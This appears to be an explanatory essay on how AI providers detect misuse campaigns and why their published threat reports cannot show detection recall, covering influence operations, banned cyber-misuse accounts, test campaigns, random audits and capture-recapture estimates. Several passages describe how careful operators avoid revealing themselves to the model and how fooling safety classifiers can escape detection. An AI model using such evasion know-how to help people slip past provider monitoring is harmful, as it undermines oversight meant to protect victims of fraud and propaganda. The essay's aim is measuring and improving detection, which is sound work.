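At an online OpenAI event in June (OpenAI, 2026), the host said the company's investigators had identified 61 misuse operations in a little over two years. One investigator described their reports as a view from "our little slice of the AI world". A higher count next year could mean that campaigns have become more common, that OpenAI has improved its detectors, or that it has decided to publish more cases.

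Missed campaigns may also differ from the published ones. Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no real engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. An operation it missed would have had more time to build one.

### How Anthropic found nine influence operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report briefly explains how the company found each of its nine influence operations.

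| How Anthropic found them | Operations | Number |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Tips from outside | Central African Republic, Kenya | 2 |
| "Internal detections" | Malaysia, Russian state media | 2 |
| Its own investigations | French news sites, Iranian state bodies, Bangladesh, Iranian exile opposition, United Arab Emirates | 5 |

Anthropic doesn't say what kind of signal, such as a repeated prompt, a link between accounts or an incriminating remark, exposed any of the seven operations it discovered on its own. The report doesn't define "detections" or "investigations". The first may mean automated flags, and the second may mean that a person was already looking for something.

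The two tips suggest that Anthropic's own detection hadn't yet found those operations. But two out of nine isn't a miss rate, because the table leaves out every campaign that neither Anthropic nor an outsider noticed. OpenAI's investigation of a scam group in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), also began with an outside lead, in this case from WhatsApp.

### Operators who gave themselves away

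Many operators in these reports told the model what they were doing. In the romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Bangladeshi operator called the output "fake news" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The UAE-linked operator's doctrine file named the senior officials meant to receive the work.

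Office paperwork is another common giveaway. The accounts in OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) generated social media posts in bulk and also drafted internal performance reviews, and one user mentioned working for China's propaganda department. Both Chinese groups in the June 2026 report had ChatGPT edit their work reports. According to OpenAI, one group's reports suggested its company worked for provincial governments.

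"Dark Clark" is OpenAI's name for the Russian operation behind the fake research centre in Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. In one report, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news story about one such event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

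OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the highest rating OpenAI had given any operation it disrupted. A detector that looked for batches of similar posts would have had little to analyze, because in most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators create campaign content. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

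Such reports can also describe campaigns that the provider couldn't have seen. The Chinese user who had ChatGPT polish reports on "cyber special operations" mentioned more than 100 tactics. One was to spread fake obituaries and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found that such a rumour had circulated in August 2023. But operators exaggerate to their bosses, so a provider can't simply add the campaigns in these reports to its total. The Dark Clark operators, for example, took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

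### What a careful operator would leave

A careful operator could write status reports in a word processor and never mention an employer. The provider would then have to rely on templates, timing, payment details and links between accounts, all of which also appear among honest customers. One of OpenAI's investigators listed several indicators, including what users tell the model about themselves, the language they write in and their time zone.

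Because careful operators are harder to catch, the many confessions in threat reports don't show that most operators confess. The reports probably also overrepresent large teams. If each worker has a 1% chance of revealing the campaign to the model, the chance that at least one does is 95% for a team of 300 and 3% for a team of three.

Large operations are also easier to notice because of their volume. OpenAI's investigators described one that used the API to run what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. Its size created "a really big signal", and banning it took the whole operation offline for about ten weeks.

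Few operators are careful about everything. Even the Iranian operators who used VPNs named their institutions in conversation. Such mistakes may let a provider catch fairly disciplined groups, but the provider can't tell from the groups it catches how many others made no such mistake.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Much larger samples have the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The sample therefore leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught and those it caught but knew little about.

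The study is good evidence of what these 832 actors did. Of these, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities, while only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But we can't conclude from this sample that 69% of all attackers who use Claude develop such capabilities, because malware requests may be easier to recognise than other requests, which would make that share too high.

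The trend over time is harder to interpret. The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could even account for the whole increase. In this invented example, the same 600 lower-risk and 600 higher-risk actors are active in both halves of the year, and only the detector changes.

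| | Lower-risk actors caught | Higher-risk actors caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| First half | 120 (20%) | 60 (10%) | 33% |
| Second half | 120 (20%) | 150 (25%) | 56% |

Guru and colleagues also report that techniques attackers use after breaking into a network became more common. This fits their view that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but catching more of the higher-risk actors would produce the same increase in the sample. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which may also have helped find the accounts. An actor who fools the classifiers could therefore escape detection, or receive too low a score if caught.

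A detector that counted techniques would not have singled out the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it had Claude carry out a chain of attack steps with little human help.

### Planting test campaigns

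A provider can measure recall directly by running its own test campaigns. Testers open accounts the way real operators do, generate harmful-looking material without telling the investigators, and see whether anyone notices. Recall can then be calculated because the testers know the total number of campaigns, which the provider doesn't know for real abuse.

Suppose testers plant 20 campaigns and the investigators find 14. The estimated recall is 70%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The provider would need to plant around 320 campaigns to estimate recall to within about five percentage points.

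The result also depends on how the testers behave. They might plant both careless campaigns, in which the prompts mention the fraud, and careful ones. If the provider finds 90% of the careless campaigns and 20% of the careful ones, its overall recall is 76% if four-fifths of real campaigns are careless, but 34% if only one-fifth are. The provider doesn't know the real proportions. Testers who copy past cases will probably plant too many campaigns of the kind the provider already knows how to catch.

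Testers also can't let planted campaigns cause real harm. They could generate 400 bakery letters but not send them, so no baker would complain and no platform would pass on a lead. The test would measure only the provider's own detection and leave out outside tips, which Anthropic needed for two of the nine influence operations it found.

### Auditing random accounts

A provider can also pick accounts at random, including ones that no detector has flagged, and investigate each thoroughly. Unlike a test with planted campaigns, this samples real abuse in the proportions in which it occurs.

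Abuse is so rare that even a large random audit gives only a rough estimate of how much was missed. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, the detector missed 400 abusive accounts among the 989,410 it didn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain about four of them. Reviewing the sample at 20 minutes per account would take more than 3,300 hours. If the audit found four, the provider could conclude only that it had missed somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 accounts, because chance has a large effect on such a small count. If only 100 of 10 million accounts belonged to campaigns, a sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

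Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily requires fewer reviews. Suppose half of the 400 missed accounts are among 20,000 that scored just below the detector's threshold. Reviewers who checked 2,000 of these at random would find about 20 abusive accounts, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 200 for that group. The other 200 would be spread among nearly a million accounts with low scores, where careful operators are most likely to be.

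An audit of a random sample of accounts is more likely to find large campaigns than small ones, so it doesn't directly give the number of campaigns. A 1% sample has a 39% chance of including at least one account from a campaign with 50 accounts, but only a 1% chance of including a campaign with a single account. The provider can correct for this by giving small campaigns more weight, but first it has to work out how many accounts each campaign has.

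Reviewers can also miss abuse, for example by mistaking the bakery operator for a real trademark agent. The provider could measure how often this happens by secretly planting abusive accounts in the audit. If reviewers recognised only half of them, the provider could double its estimate, assuming the planted accounts were as hard to recognise as the real ones.

An audit would seriously intrude on privacy, because staff would read the conversations of thousands of customers who had given no cause for suspicion. It also couldn't cover past exchanges under zero data retention.

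### Comparing two lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a new catch have marks.

Suppose a provider finds 60 campaigns, outsiders find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The provider found 12 of the outsiders' 20 campaigns, or 60%. If it found the same share of all campaigns, its 60 are 60% of the total, so there were 100. In general, with lists of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> campaigns and *m* on both,

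$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 20}{12} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 68 different campaigns, which leaves an estimated 32 that are on neither list. Chapman's estimate, which corrects the formula for small numbers, gives a total of about 98 campaigns, with a 95% interval of roughly 69 to 126. The provider's recall could therefore be from 48% to 87%, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

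The most doubtful assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. It fails when some operators are careless, because their campaigns are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 campaigns, 100 careless and 100 careful. The provider finds 60% of the careless ones and outsiders independently find 20%, but nobody finds any of the careful ones. The lists will contain 60 and 20 campaigns, with an overlap of about 12. The estimate will be about 100 however many careful campaigns there are, so the provider will believe its recall is 60% when it is 30%.

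If the provider finds 6% of the 100 careful campaigns and outsiders find 2%, the estimate rises only to about 120. It is still far too low, because careless operators run nearly all the campaigns that both find.

Tips cause a similar error, because a campaign that outsiders report to the provider ends up on both lists. Suppose the provider would have missed four of the 12 shared campaigns without a tip. Its own list would then have 56 campaigns, with eight on both lists, and the estimate would be 56 × 20 / 8 = 140. A provider using this method should therefore record who found each campaign first.

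The estimate can also be too high, because outsiders often can't tell which company's model a campaign used. If five of the eight campaigns that only outsiders found used other companies' models, they don't belong in the calculation, and the estimate falls to 60 × 15 / 12 = 75.

It can be difficult to decide whether two entries are the same campaign. Anthropic linked the operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found evidence connecting Dark Clark to Politology too. Somebody comparing the companies' lists could count these as one campaign because of the shared link to Politology, or as two because one targeted Africa and the other Latin America. In the original example, wrongly matching two more pairs would lower the estimate from 100 to about 86.

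### The lack of a published test

No AI provider, government institute or academic group appears to have published an estimate of the share of real misuse campaigns that a provider detects. Researchers have planted invented campaigns in experiments, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram channels, but those results apply only to the researchers' own detectors and data.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the closest test of capture-recapture. Theodoro used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. The experiments also kept a separate, complete record, so Theodoro could check the estimates against the true number.

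In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs because of problems with their records, and counting those as failures would reduce the success rate from 97% to 90%. The method worked because one source recorded what the agent had changed. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had interrupted both logs at the same moments, so they tended to miss the same actions.

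This suggests that a second list from a bank or from victims would be more useful to an AI provider than one from another AI company. Two AI companies may both need operators to reveal too much to the model before they can detect a campaign, whereas a bank would see the bakery owners' payments however carefully the operator wrote the prompts.

Theodoro also simulated a problem much like the one careful operators pose. Some actions were invisible to one source, and the other logs were more likely to lose those same actions. When the logs lost them 10% more often, the interval contained the true number only 65% of the time. At 20% more often, it did so only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an investigator could not have told from the estimate that anything was wrong.

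In a neighbouring field, *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) describes a system for finding campaigns that spread *infostealers*, malware that steals passwords and other data. The system grouped nearly 54,000 records from infected computers by the lure that had tricked each victim, such as a supposed free copy of Photoshop. When Ruellan evaluated the results by hand, the system had done worse on small campaigns than on large and medium-sized ones, all of which it had found, though it had merged one of them with another.

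The campaigns an AI provider misses might also be mostly small, in which case it would catch a larger share of the abusive messages than of the campaigns. But a campaign that uses the model only a little can still do a lot of harm, as Dark Clark did with a fake email to schools.
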